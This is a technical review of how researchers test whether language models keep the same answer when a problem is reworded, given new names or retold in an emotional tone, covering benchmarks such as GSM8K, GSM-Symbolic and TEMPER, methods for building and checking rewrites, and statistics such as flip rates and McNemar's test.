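# Whether language models give the same answer when a problem is worded differently or emotionally

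## The question these tests ask

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who use them to solve problems may describe the same problem differently. One student might copy out a textbook exercise, while another types the same exercise angrily. Researchers who study robustness test whether a model's answer stays the same when only the wording or tone changes. They take a problem with a known answer, rewrite it, and compare the model's answers to the two versions.

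Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, use a problem about a man named Elvis. Shortened, and with two further variations, it looks like this:

| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Elvis drives west from his house for 5 hours, then turns and drives east for 8 hours, always at 18 mph. How far is he from his house? | 54 miles |
| New numbers | Elvis drives west from his house for 4 hours, then turns and drives east for 9 hours, always at 20 mph. How far is he from his house? | 100 miles |
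| New name | Ingrid drives west from her house for 5 hours, then turns and drives east for 8 hours, always at 18 mph. How far is she from her house? | 54 miles |
| Told in disgust | Ugh, Elvis wasted a disgusting 5 hours driving west, then dragged himself back east for 8 revolting hours, at a pathetic 18 mph all the way. How far is he from his house? | 54 miles |

Only the new numbers should change the answer. A driver who goes 8 hours east and then 5 hours west at 18 mph ends up 54 miles from home, whatever the driver's name is and however sour the narrator sounds. Dokme and colleagues gave a longer disgusted version of the problem to Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model had answered 54 to the original, to a neutral rewording and to a wordy paraphrase. It answered 234 to the disgusted version, which is 13 hours times 18 mph, the total distance driven rather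 than the distance from home. One problem and one small model prove little, but the case shows the kind of failure these tests are meant to detect.

Researchers call a deliberate change to a problem's text a perturbation. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it leaves the facts, the question and the correct answer unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical version of this rule, which requires that the expected answer stay the same and that no information needed to solve the problem be lost.

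A model is invariant if it gives the same answer to all meaning-preserving versions of a problem. If f(x) is the model's final answer to problem x, invariance requires f(x′) = f(x) for every meaning-preserving rewrite x′. A model that answered 234 miles to every version of the Elvis problem would meet this condition whether or not that was correct, so a test must also measure accuracy. Some requests, such as a request for advice, have no single right answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) loosens the condition for these requests. The conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone of the replies should be about equally likely under both prompts, but the exact words may differ.

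In *InvariantBench*, Wasi, Khan and colleagues treat invariance as a fundamental property of reasoning, because a solver who has extracted "5 west, 8 east, 18 mph" no longer needs the adjectives. But a model that fails may still have reasoned, since people who can do the arithmetic also sometimes misread a cluttered question.

Researchers want selective invariance, which means that a model's response stays the same when irrelevant features of a prompt change but adapts when relevant ones do. Invariance alone would be a poor goal, since a model that ignored new numbers would be useless. Demir and colleagues label a pair of prompts "invariant" if both should get the same response, "dependent" if a good response needs the detail that differs, and "agnostic" if either treatment is acceptable. Tone can also carry information, as when a message reveals that its writer is in distress, but it carries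 none in the Elvis problem.

### Four classes of change

Structural perturbations change a problem's numbers, steps, order, options or format. Only some of them preserve its meaning. New numbers usually change the correct answer, but shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question or writing "60 percent" instead of "60%" does not.

Demographic perturbations change the stated or implied identity of a person in the problem, such as their name, gender or race. For example, a test might change Elvis to Ingrid. Such a change should never affect the answer to an arithmetic problem, but the answer to a medical question may depend on the patient's sex.

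Affective perturbations change the emotional tone of the text. An emotional prefix puts an emotional remark before the problem and leaves the problem unchanged, while an emotional rewrite rewords the problem's own sentences in an emotional tone. The disgusted Elvis is an emotional rewrite. It would have been a prefix if the narrator had only complained about the homework before copying out the neutral text.

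Linguistic perturbations change a problem's wording, sentence structure, register (level of formality), dialect or fluency. Examples include an Elvis problem written in legalistic language and one with the grammar mistakes of someone still learning English.

These classes overlap, because making a text angry means changing its words. Every emotional rewrite is therefore also a linguistic change, and an experimenter who wants to attribute a drop in accuracy to the anger has to show that a calm rewording of similar size doesn't lower accuracy. Dokme and colleagues found that emotional rewrites lowered accuracy while unemotional paraphrases did not. Models are known to be sensitive to wording, but Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found that emotional appeals hardly changed models' decisions when a rule settled the case. The two results differ on the effect of emotion,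 but in both cases a model's response to tone is a bad guide to its response to wording.

Some experiments fall into several classes. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) describe the variations in *MathRobust-LV* as linguistic, but one variation turns two dog walkers named Denali and Nate into two book collectors named Alice and Bob, and changes the unknown from x to y. The numbers and the answer stay the same, but the names, setting and notation all change, so if a model fails on the new version, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

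Other researchers group these changes differently. Romanou and colleagues sort perturbations by the part of the prompt they change, so they put emotional phrases and invented personas together under added context. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) uses three families: social register, surface noise and structural rewriting. Its social register family mixes tone with wording by including politeness, hedging and negative social framing. Its structural rewriting family includes turning a question into a command, which is a linguistic change in the terms above. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses seven families, none of which concerns emotion, dialect or identity.

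These differences matter when comparing results. Tran (2026) points out in *perturber*, a software library of 68 ready-made perturbations, that even "typos" can mean different edits in different studies. Some of the disagreement between studies may simply come from these differences in edits.

### From CheckList to GSM-Symbolic

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave the invariance test its usual form. Its method, CheckList, borrows from metamorphic testing, a software engineering practice that checks how two outputs relate to each other without needing to know the right output for either. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter and expects the same prediction, while in a directional test the change should move the prediction in a known direction.

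CheckList ran these tests on commercial programs that judge whether a message to an airline is positive or negative, among other systems. Swapping one place name for another, such as Cuba for Canada, should not change the verdict, but Google's program failed 20.8 percent of such tests and 15.1 percent of those that swapped people's names. The directional tests included insults. Adding "You are lame." to a message should not make the verdict more positive, and Google's program failed 34.6 percent of tests of this type. That task was to measure emotional tone, but the same insult would be irrelevant beside an arithmetic problem, so whether the answer should stay the same depends on the question as well as on the edit.

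CheckList dealt mainly with programs that return a label or pick out a short answer. Later work turned to models that write out solutions to multi-step problems, and much of it uses GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced this collection of about 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The Elvis problem comes from GSM8K.

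Two other benchmarks, or standard test collections, recur in this literature. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. ARC-Challenge has 2,590 school science questions, nearly all with four options. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, kept only questions for it that two simple programs both got wrong, one that searched for matching sentences and one that counted which words tend to occur together.

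How a model performs on any of these depends on how the experimenter runs it. Chain-of-thought prompting leads the model to write out its intermediate steps before the final answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) calls it a foundational technique. The prompt may contain worked examples (eight of them in "8-shot" prompting) or none ("zero-shot"). Writing out the steps can greatly improve accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give its answer outright instead of writing out the steps first, its accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent.

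Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each next piece of text. At 0, the model always picks the most likely one, so running the same text again gives nearly the same result. Dokme and colleagues used 0, while Kirtane and colleagues ran their open models at 0.6, where an answer can change even when the problem stays the same. Researchers therefore need to know how much answers change from rerunning alone.

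GSM8K is public and fixed, so its questions may be in models' training data, which is a weakness in a test of reasoning. To address this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its problems into templates in *GSM-Symbolic*. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range of values, and added conditions to keep the results sensible, such as requiring divisions to give whole numbers. They generated 50 problems from each template, making 50 test sets of 100 problems each, and ran 25 models on these sets with 8-shot chain-of-thought prompting and no random sampling of the output.

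Scores varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was on the high side of the range, which fits the suspicion that those problems were in the training data. For others, including GPT-4o and Llama3-8b, the average drop from the original score was negligible.

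The spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that slips at random on some share of problems would also score differently on fifty different sets of a hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a more telling experiment in which they varied names and numbers separately. When only the names changed, scores still varied but stayed close to those on the original problems. Scores fell more when the numbers changed, and most when both did. Kirtane and colleagues object that GSM-Symbolic mixes linguistic with mathematical change, which is a fair criticism of the main benchmark, but they overlook this separate comparison. Changing the numbers also changes the calculation and may make it harder, though Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the values near the original ranges to limit this. Only the names condition is therefore a strict test of invariance, and the models of 2024 did fairly well on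 it.

In another experiment in the same paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model on problems of this type, by more than 65 percent for the worst. An emotional remark also adds text that doesn't affect the answer, but the comparison is limited because an insult, unlike the kiwi clause, doesn't contain a number the model can misuse.

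### Why tone and wording are harder to vary

A template works because its parts can be replaced and restored. A program can change Elvis to Ingrid, correct the pronouns, and later reverse the changes to recover the original text exactly. Demir and colleagues use fixed rules like these to turn a sentence about a female patient into the same sentence about a male one, and the reverse. Reordering answer options is just as mechanical. Even simple edits need some care. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) swapped names or reformatted numbers in 677 GSM8K problems and discarded every pair in which the edit had made the problem ambiguous. But a person can see what the program changed, because the rest of the text stays the same.

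A program following fixed rules can put a whole problem into capital letters, which Tran notes a reader may take for shouting, or paste in a stock complaint. But retelling the problem angrily requires a person or a model to write new sentences. Paraphrases and changes of register also require new sentences, and Tran's library uses a language model for these because, in Tran's words, they are transformations "a deterministic transform cannot" produce. The model's output may differ each time, and it differs more from the original than text with only individual characters edited. On a scale where 0 means identical text, the median distance from the original was 0.52 for the model's rewrites and 0.13 for character edits.

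Dialect is a partial exception. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, creates its dialect versions with transformations that apply grammatical features documented for each variety of English. The transformations apply those features at the highest density on record, as a deliberate worst case, so the dialect is heavier than most of its speakers would write.

Nor can anyone check a rewrite by undoing it. The neutral rewording of the Elvis problem in *TEMPER* has 35 words, while the original has 46. It is a third text, and comparing it with the original raises the same question of whether two texts pose the same problem. Golsefid requires no test of meaning for a change of format, since every word and number is still in place. For a paraphrase, Golsefid requires a test of whether the new text logically implies the old, and then has a language model judge whether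 the content and answer are unchanged.

It can be hard to tell whether a rewrite has changed the problem. The full disgusted version of the Elvis problem asks how far he is from his house while "crawling in some filthy state". Most readers will take the phrase as an insult, but a literal-minded reader might wonder whether Elvis is still driving, or whether "state" means a U.S. state. If a model gets this version wrong, the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the disgust disturbed its reasoning or the rewrite made the problem unclear.

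## Rewriting a problem without changing its answer

The disgusted version of the Elvis problem can test a model only if it has the same answer as the original. Researchers usually build sets of such rewrites in four steps: they choose source problems, generate rewrites, filter out bad ones automatically, and ask people to check some or all of the rest. If an error in a rewrite gets through, it is counted as a mistake by the model.

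If 1 percent of the rewrites contain an error, those errors can add at most 1 percentage point to the accuracy drop. That is a small part of a 10-point drop, but it could account for all of a 1-point drop.

### Choosing source problems

Golsefid chose grade-school arithmetic because each problem has one unambiguous number as its answer, so the correct answer is not in dispute if a model changes its answer after a rewrite. In *Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 129 problems from GSM8K for a test set called MathCheck, spread evenly over solutions of two to eight steps. For *TEMPER*, Dokme and colleagues took 400 problems from GSM8K, 300 from the arithmetic collection MultiArith and 200 from ARC-Challenge. They rewrote each problem to express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise in turn, for a total of 5,400 rewrites.

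Some source problems are already flawed before they are rewritten. In one, someone divides a bag of flour into 8 portions of 2 kilograms, and the question then asks how much flour three bags held. The jump from one bag to three is confusing in the original, but a model that checked the rewrites for Dokme and colleagues marked this as a flaw in the rewrite.

### Four ways to produce a rewrite

Rewrites made by fixed rules are the easiest to reproduce. The rule-based perturbations in Tran's library return identical text given the same input, settings and random seed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses only rule-based edits, because rephrasing can introduce ambiguity, and tells the model how to decode each one. But such rules can't produce an angry narrator, and they can also damage meaning. One of Tran's swaps "their" for "there", and a model judge found that only 74 percent of word-level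 edits kept the same meaning, compared with all of the formatting edits.

More complex rules are possible with a parser, which labels the grammatical role of each word. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a parser to decide which structural changes each sentence allowed. For example, a sentence could be switched from active to passive only if it had a subject and a direct object, the subject wasn't "it" and the main verb wasn't "have". Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, then wrote the new sentence.

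Kostić and colleagues used the same model to substitute synonyms, with instructions to preserve technical terms, but it didn't always do so. In the example they print, a multiple-choice question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". Both options are names of theories, so their words can't be replaced with synonyms. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of their rewrites, so some of the accuracy loss they found after synonym substitution may come from damaged terms.

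Prompting a model to rewrite the whole problem takes the least work, but the instructions need care. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) prompts for a given tone but forbids any change of sentiment, which makes sense when the tone is formal but very little sense when it is angry. *AgentDiff* (2026) limits the model to replacing two or three common verbs or adjectives. If the output is empty, unchanged or an echo of the prompt, the program retries up to twice, then applies a fixed word-replacement rule if the retries fail.

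Human writers produce the most natural text, but they are slow. Zhou and colleagues generated MathCheck with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, because making such data by hand is laborious. Dokme and colleagues wrote 20 messages themselves in the style of real users, but only for comparison. A smaller OpenAI model rated how plausibly a person might send each text to an AI assistant, from 1 to 5. The 20 messages scored 5.0, the original problems 3.30 and the emotional rewrites 2.88. Angry rewrites scored higher, at 4.30, perhaps because people complain about homework.

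| Generator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, with or without a parser | Clear record of what changed | Cannot retell a problem in a new tone |
| Prompted model | New sentences without any training | May miss the tone or alter a quantity |
| Trained translator | Reliable control of tone | Needs many training examples |
| Human writers | Natural text | Too slow for thousands of rewrites |

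### The translator behind TEMPER

Dokme and colleagues trained a model solely to translate between neutral and emotional language. They started with 10,000 problems from three math collections other than GSM8K, so that the model would not train on the GSM8K problems it later had to rewrite. The large language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote emotional versions of these problems. This produced 126,000 training pairs: 60,000 from neutral to emotional, 60,000 from emotional to neutral, and 6,000 in which the text stays the same. Because it was trained in both directions, the model can also remove emotion from a problem.

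The student model, which learns from these pairs, is Llama-3.1-8B. Its teacher is a much smaller program that classifies text as neutral or as one of the six emotions. Dokme and colleagues first used 72,000 emotional math texts to train an extra stage for the classifier, which compresses its internal description of a text into 100 numbers before it names the emotion. These numbers record which emotion the text expresses, how strong it is, and how the text expresses it. The researchers then froze the teacher, so that only the student changed during the translator's training.

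The student learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from what the trainers want:

L = L_CE + λ · L_aux

L_CE, the cross-entropy loss, is high when the student gives a low probability to the next piece of text in DeepSeek's version. Reducing it teaches the student to write that version, including its numbers. L_aux measures the student's distance from the teacher. To compute it, the program averages the student's internal state over the whole text, converts the average into 100 numbers, and takes the mean squared difference between these and the teacher's 100 numbers. A second type of translator compares only the probabilities of the seven labels. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much this emotional match counts.

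L_aux does not reward keeping the 5 hours or the 18 mph. As λ grows, the student gains more from sounding sad than from stating the problem. The table shows the result for the 100-number version, with one attempt per rewrite and no filtering. The column on quantities covers 600 rewrites at each setting, while the model judge and the human annotators each saw only 20.

| λ | Emotional intensity, rated by people (1–10) | Rewrites with all quantities | Same problem, according to the model judge | Same problem, according to annotators |
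|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 97.7% | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 98.0% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 66.5% | 10% | 83% |
| 400 | 8.1 | 0.2% | 0% | 38% |

One source problem concerns a company that makes 5,000 chocolate bars a day. At λ = 0.02, the company still makes 5,000 bars, but "in one lonely day". At λ = 400, the text reads "a forgotten heart, a boulder, an old heart", with no company, bars or question.

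Dokme and colleagues therefore built the benchmark with weights of 0.5 or less, at which the teacher has little effect. With retries allowed, a translator trained without the teacher (λ = 0) conveyed the target emotion 99.1 percent of the time and kept all quantities 99.0 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 and 98.9 percent at λ = 0.02. Nearly all of the translators' performance comes from ordinary training on DeepSeek's examples. The teacher mostly adds variety, since each of the five translators phrases a problem a little differently.

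Training the translators seems to help. When Dokme and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 two examples and asked it to express anger, a classifier recognized anger in only 30.1 percent of the results, compared with 98 percent or more for the trained translators. They also compared errors in 2,400 GSM8K rewrites from each source. Based on two model judges followed by a hand check, the error rate was 0.12 percent for the translator, 0.71 percent for DeepSeek with a detailed prompt and 1.04 percent with a terse one. These rates count only the errors that the judges noticed. DeepSeek's errors followed patterns. For instance, it turned 1/8 into "half", and it got one problem wrong in all six emotions.

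### Filtering and checking

The first filter usually checks that the numbers match. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accepts a paraphrase only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original, and otherwise repeats the request. Dokme and colleagues also require the rewrite to keep words such as "each", "per", "twice" and "half", and reject any rewrite that gives away the solution. They point out that "3 apples per basket" could become "3 baskets of apples" without any number changing. The translator gets up to three attempts, each with less randomness than the last.

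A model judge can catch errors of that kind, but the result depends largely on what researchers ask it. *Same Question, Different Answers* asks its judge whether two questions are interchangeable and carry the same assumptions. *AgentDiff* asks only whether correct solutions to both would give the same answer, which is closer to what an invariance test needs. Tran's judge compared the meaning of whole messages, and it often counted an emotional remark before a question as a change of meaning, even though the question itself had not changed. The same judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", even though a question with that opening is unlikely to mean the same thing.

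A problem in *TEMPER* shows why several filters are better than one. Maddison has 5 boxes with 50 marbles each and gets 20 more from a friend, so she has 270. In the sad rewrite, she once had 5 boxes of 50 marbles, but now each box is "still empty", and her friend offers her 20. The rewrite keeps all three numbers, and human annotators judged it to be the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, detected the difference, and Dokme and colleagues removed the rewrite.

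The annotators were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three of them judged each of 140 rewrites, and the majority approved every one. Their approval is weak evidence that the rewrites were faithful, because annotators also accepted 38 percent of the texts in the bottom row of the table above, almost all of which had lost their numbers.

Dokme and colleagues then read every rewrite that Haiku had flagged and concluded that translation into emotional language had changed the problem in 0.8 to 1.4 percent of cases. They replaced those rewrites with another translator's version. From the versions that passed, they kept the one least similar to the original, to get the strongest emotional change. This choice may also favor rewrites with undetected errors, since a rewrite that changes the problem is likely to be less similar to the original.

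At least one rewrite seems to have got through screening even though it may change the answer. In the original problem, children stand 8 to a row, with 7 rows for each of 5 schools, so there are 280 children. The fearful version has 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools". Llama-3.1-8B multiplied 7 by 8 to get 56, which Dokme and colleagues present as a case of fear making a model skip a step. But if 7 rows are divided among 5 schools, there are only 7 rows in total, so 56 is correct.

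Other checks give error rates of a few percent. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged 1,072 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic filter on 96.9 to 98.0 percent, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't show how often two people would agree with each other. Errors may be more common in complex text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) paraphrased models' written reasoning rather than problems, and a model judge accepted 98 percent of the paraphrases in science, but 93 percent in math and 92 percent in logic.

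Some paraphrasing errors are so slight that people may reasonably disagree about them. A school science question in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) asks which two terms describe weather. A paraphrase changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected that the question asks for two terms and the new option doesn't contain any.

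Error rates like these matter more when researchers search for rewrites that make a model fail. Hou, Xiao and colleagues do this in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* with a program that rewrites a problem, checks the rewrite and tries again until the model fails. If 1 percent of the rewrites that passed the check were faulty and always produced a "wrong" answer, and the model failed on 3 percent of the sound ones, about a quarter of the failures found would come from faulty rewrites.

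### Auditing rewrites with a panel of models

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, looked for faulty paraphrases by comparing nine models' answers. They took theorems that the proof-checking program Lean had verified, asked GPT-4o to reword them in eight ways, and asked the models whether each statement was true. Since every theorem is true, the right answer to every paraphrase should be "true".

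One of the eight ways to reword a problem is to change the connecting words, such as "if" or "exactly when". For example, if a number divides both m and n, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o paraphrased this theorem to say that a number divides the sum of two numbers "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. It made this error despite instructions to preserve the exact logical content. Of the 15 connective paraphrases that Thomas and Thomas audited, 7 (47 percent) had an error of this kind. Removing those 7 cut the models' apparent failure rate on connective changes from 22 to about 11 percent.

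Some answers still changed with the wording after the cleaning. Among 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, at least one sound paraphrase changed DeepSeek-V3's answer on 4.7 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 41.9 percent.

Thomas and Thomas's method flags a paraphrase if at least six of the nine models answer the original correctly and the paraphrase wrongly. Models from different companies should fail on different wordings, so if most of them fail on the same one, the label is probably wrong and the models right. The audit costs less than $10 and doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which paraphrases are sound. Thomas and Thomas calculate that nine models would catch a faulty paraphrase 98.2 percent of the time if each has an 87.5 percent chance of rejecting it. They say this figure holds even if models tend to make the same mistakes, but their formula assumes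 that each model errs independently.

They then applied the audit to MathCheck, using four models instead of nine, and flagged a paraphrase if all four solved the original and at least three failed on the paraphrase. This flagged 4 of the 129 original-paraphrase pairs. Thomas and Thomas describe MathCheck's own checking as a test of fluency only, but Zhou and colleagues report that three trained graduate students checked all the data by hand and that 84.61 percent of the generated items passed. If so, the flagged paraphrases also passed human review.

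Removing the four groups changed the ranking. The counts below follow from the percentages that Thomas and Thomas report.

| Model | Both versions right, of 129 groups | Rank | Both versions right, of the remaining 125 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 1 | 123 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 2 | 119 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 3 | 121 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 120 | 4 | 120 | 3 |

GPT-4o fell from second to fourth because it had given the expected answer on three of the four groups, while the other models had failed on all four. But the models were only one group apart before the change, so almost any small change could have reordered them. The audit also removes the paraphrases that most of the panel fails, which penalizes any model that handles them better than the rest. If the three paraphrases were hard but fair, GPT-4o dropped in the ranking because it was more robust.

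At least one of the four paraphrases may have been fair. The original problem describes an activity that takes 0.5 hours a day for 7 days, at a rate of 10 per hour, so the answer is 35. The paraphrase says 30 minutes a day, and all four models multiplied 10 by 30 by 7 to get 2,100. Thomas and Thomas blame the paraphrase, but unless it also made the hourly rate unclear, the answer is still 35 and the models failed to convert minutes to hours. The models' agreement on a wrong answer doesn't show whether the paraphrase is faulty or they share a weakness.

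The audit also missed four faulty or ambiguous paraphrases that Thomas and Thomas found by reading 40 of the MathCheck groups themselves. In one original problem, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times Grace's 125 pounds, which is 498 pounds. The paraphrase is garbled and, read literally, gives 998. The models still answered 498, perhaps because they guessed what the writer meant or remembered the original from their training data. Since their answers matched the label, the error went unnoticed. Another paraphrase changed "four times as old" to "four times more", which strictly means five times.

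Thomas and Thomas tested this limit with statements they had deliberately made wrong. The audit caught all eight whose truth value no longer matched the label, but missed one that was wrong in a different way and whose truth value still happened to match.

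## Measuring a change in answers

Suppose 400 rewrites have passed every check. A model solves 380 of the problems in their neutral wording and 372 in the new wording, so its accuracy drops from 95 to 93 percent. It may have failed 8 problems it had solved before, with no other change, or it may have failed 20 it had solved before and solved 12 it had failed. In the table, a "broken" problem went from right to wrong, and a "repaired" one went from wrong to right.

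| | 8 broken, 0 repaired | 20 broken, 12 repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both wordings | 372 | 360 |
| Failed in both wordings | 20 | 8 |
| Accuracy drop | 2 points | 2 points |
| Flip rate | 2% | 8% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 93% | 90% |
| p-value (McNemar's test) | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| 95% interval for the drop, in points | 0.6 to 3.4 | −0.8 to 4.8 |

With b broken problems, r repaired problems and N problems in all:

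accuracy drop = (b − r) / N

flip rate = (b + r) / N

Repairs offset breaks in the accuracy drop, but the flip rate counts both, so the flip rate is four times as high in the second case even though the drop is the same. This version of the flip rate counts only changes between right and wrong answers. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) counts every change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another, and calculates a separate rate for each perturbation strength.

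Worst-case accuracy is the share of problems that the model solves in every version. If yᵢⱼ is 1 when the model solves version j of problem i and 0 when it fails:

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ yᵢⱼ

Worst-case accuracy can also mean accuracy on the type of rewrite with the lowest score, which is how Romanou and colleagues use the term. By that definition, both cases score 93 percent. If worst-case accuracy instead counts only problems solved in every version, it falls as versions are added, even if wording has no effect. A model with an independent 99 percent chance of solving each version would solve all ten versions of about 90 percent of problems.

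The accuracy drop matters most to someone who runs thousands of problems and needs many correct answers overall. Someone who asks one question can't tell whether another wording would have changed the answer, so they should care more about the flip rate and worst-case accuracy. For them, the second model is the worse choice.

Real models can also keep nearly the same accuracy while their results on individual problems change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the small model Qwen-3 4B solved 90.8 percent of GSM8K problems in the original wording and 90.7 percent by majority vote over all wordings. The majority result differed from the original one on 5.7 percent of problems, and on 23 percent the wordings did not all give the same result.

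The same study also reports breaks as a share of the problems first solved and repairs as a share of those first failed. In the second case above, these rates are 5 percent (20 of 380) and 60 percent (12 of 20). The repair rate is so high because the model first failed only 20 problems. The break rate can also mislead when reported alone, because some first successes are lucky and a model will fail some of those problems on a second try whatever the wording.

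Golsefid adds two measures for rewrites of increasing severity. Stability is accuracy with each rewrite weighted by the share of its text that changed. The collapse point is the mildest severity at which accuracy falls below 80 percent of the model's accuracy on the original problems. For a model that starts at 95 percent, that threshold is 76 percent, so neither case above would count as a collapse.

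### Testing whether a drop is due to chance

McNemar's test looks only at the problems whose result changed. If the rewording neither helps nor harms, each of those is as likely to be a break as a repair, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. When b is larger than r:

p = 2 · Σ C(b + r, k) / 2^(b + r), summed over k from b to b + r

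Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Eight breaks and no repairs are like eight heads in a row, and the chance of eight heads or eight tails is 2 in 256, or 0.008. A split of 20 to 12 is much less surprising, with a p-value of 0.22.

Many researchers use an approximation instead. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, compares (|b − r| − 1)² / (b + r) with a chi-square distribution. The approximation gives the same 0.22 for the second case but 0.013 for the first, so the exact version is safer when few results change.

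A test that ignored the pairing and compared 380 out of 400 with 372 out of 400 would give a p-value of about 0.23 in both cases, so it would miss the consistent harm in the first. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can help when comparing two models on a test of 164 programming problems. To reach p < 0.05, the models must differ by about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated runs.

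McNemar's test assumes that the problems are independent. The 5,400 rewrites in *TEMPER* are not, because they come from only 900 problems, and a model that fails the angry version of a problem may well fail the fearful one too. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, use a clustered bootstrap for such data. A program draws problems at random, with repeats allowed, keeping all versions of a problem together, and recalculates the accuracy. It repeats this many times to see how much the accuracy varies.

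### Separating wording from random variation

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times each on 150 tasks that involve calling software tools. Even at temperature 0, between 0.7 and 2.7 percent of the tasks changed result at least once, depending on the model. This noise floor is the change that occurs without any rewording.

In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.4 percent of results changed between two runs of the same questions. The number of changes per model ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, or about 11 percent of its questions. Two runs are too few to establish the noise floor, the rate at which results change when the wording stays the same, because a temporary service fault during one run would look the same as an erratic model.

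The 2 percent flip rate in the first case above is therefore within ordinary noise. The evidence that wording mattered is that all eight changes went in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance.

To measure the effect of wording on its own, researchers can run each version several times. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of K runs in which the model solves version j of problem i. These shares differ between versions partly because of the wording and partly because K runs are a small sample. Subtracting the second part leaves the between-version variance:

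between-version variance = Varⱼ(pᵢⱼ) − meanⱼ[pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ) / (K − 1)]

If a model solves the calm version of a problem in 9 of 10 runs and the angry version in 5 of 10, the variance of the two success rates is 0.08. Subtracting the sampling noise of 0.019 leaves 0.061 as the estimated effect of the wording. This estimate is unreliable for a single problem and can even be negative, so researchers average it over all problems.

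Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score divides the variance between versions of the same problem by the total variance in right and wrong answers. Differences between versions accounted for about half of the total in most of the open models they tested, and more than a quarter in commercial ones. They call their figure an upper bound because they ran each version only once, so they could not subtract the variation between repeated runs of the same version.

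The score can be much higher than the share of answers that change. In the example above, it would be 9 percent for the first case and 35 percent for the second, where only 8 percent of results changed. A model that solves 94 percent of problems overall has little total variance, so a few changes make up a large share of it.

### Controls

A drop that is larger than chance would produce may still have nothing to do with emotion. Each control below removes a rival explanation.

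| Control | Example with the Elvis problem | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | The neutral text again | The answer varies by chance |
| Neutral addition of equal length | A remark about the page number in place of a complaint | Any extra text distracts the model |
| Non-emotional paraphrase | A calm rewording that changes as many words as the angry one | Any rewording changes the answer |
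| Positive control | Elvis drives west for 4 hours instead of 5, so the answer is 72 miles | The model ignores the facts, or the test can't detect a real change |

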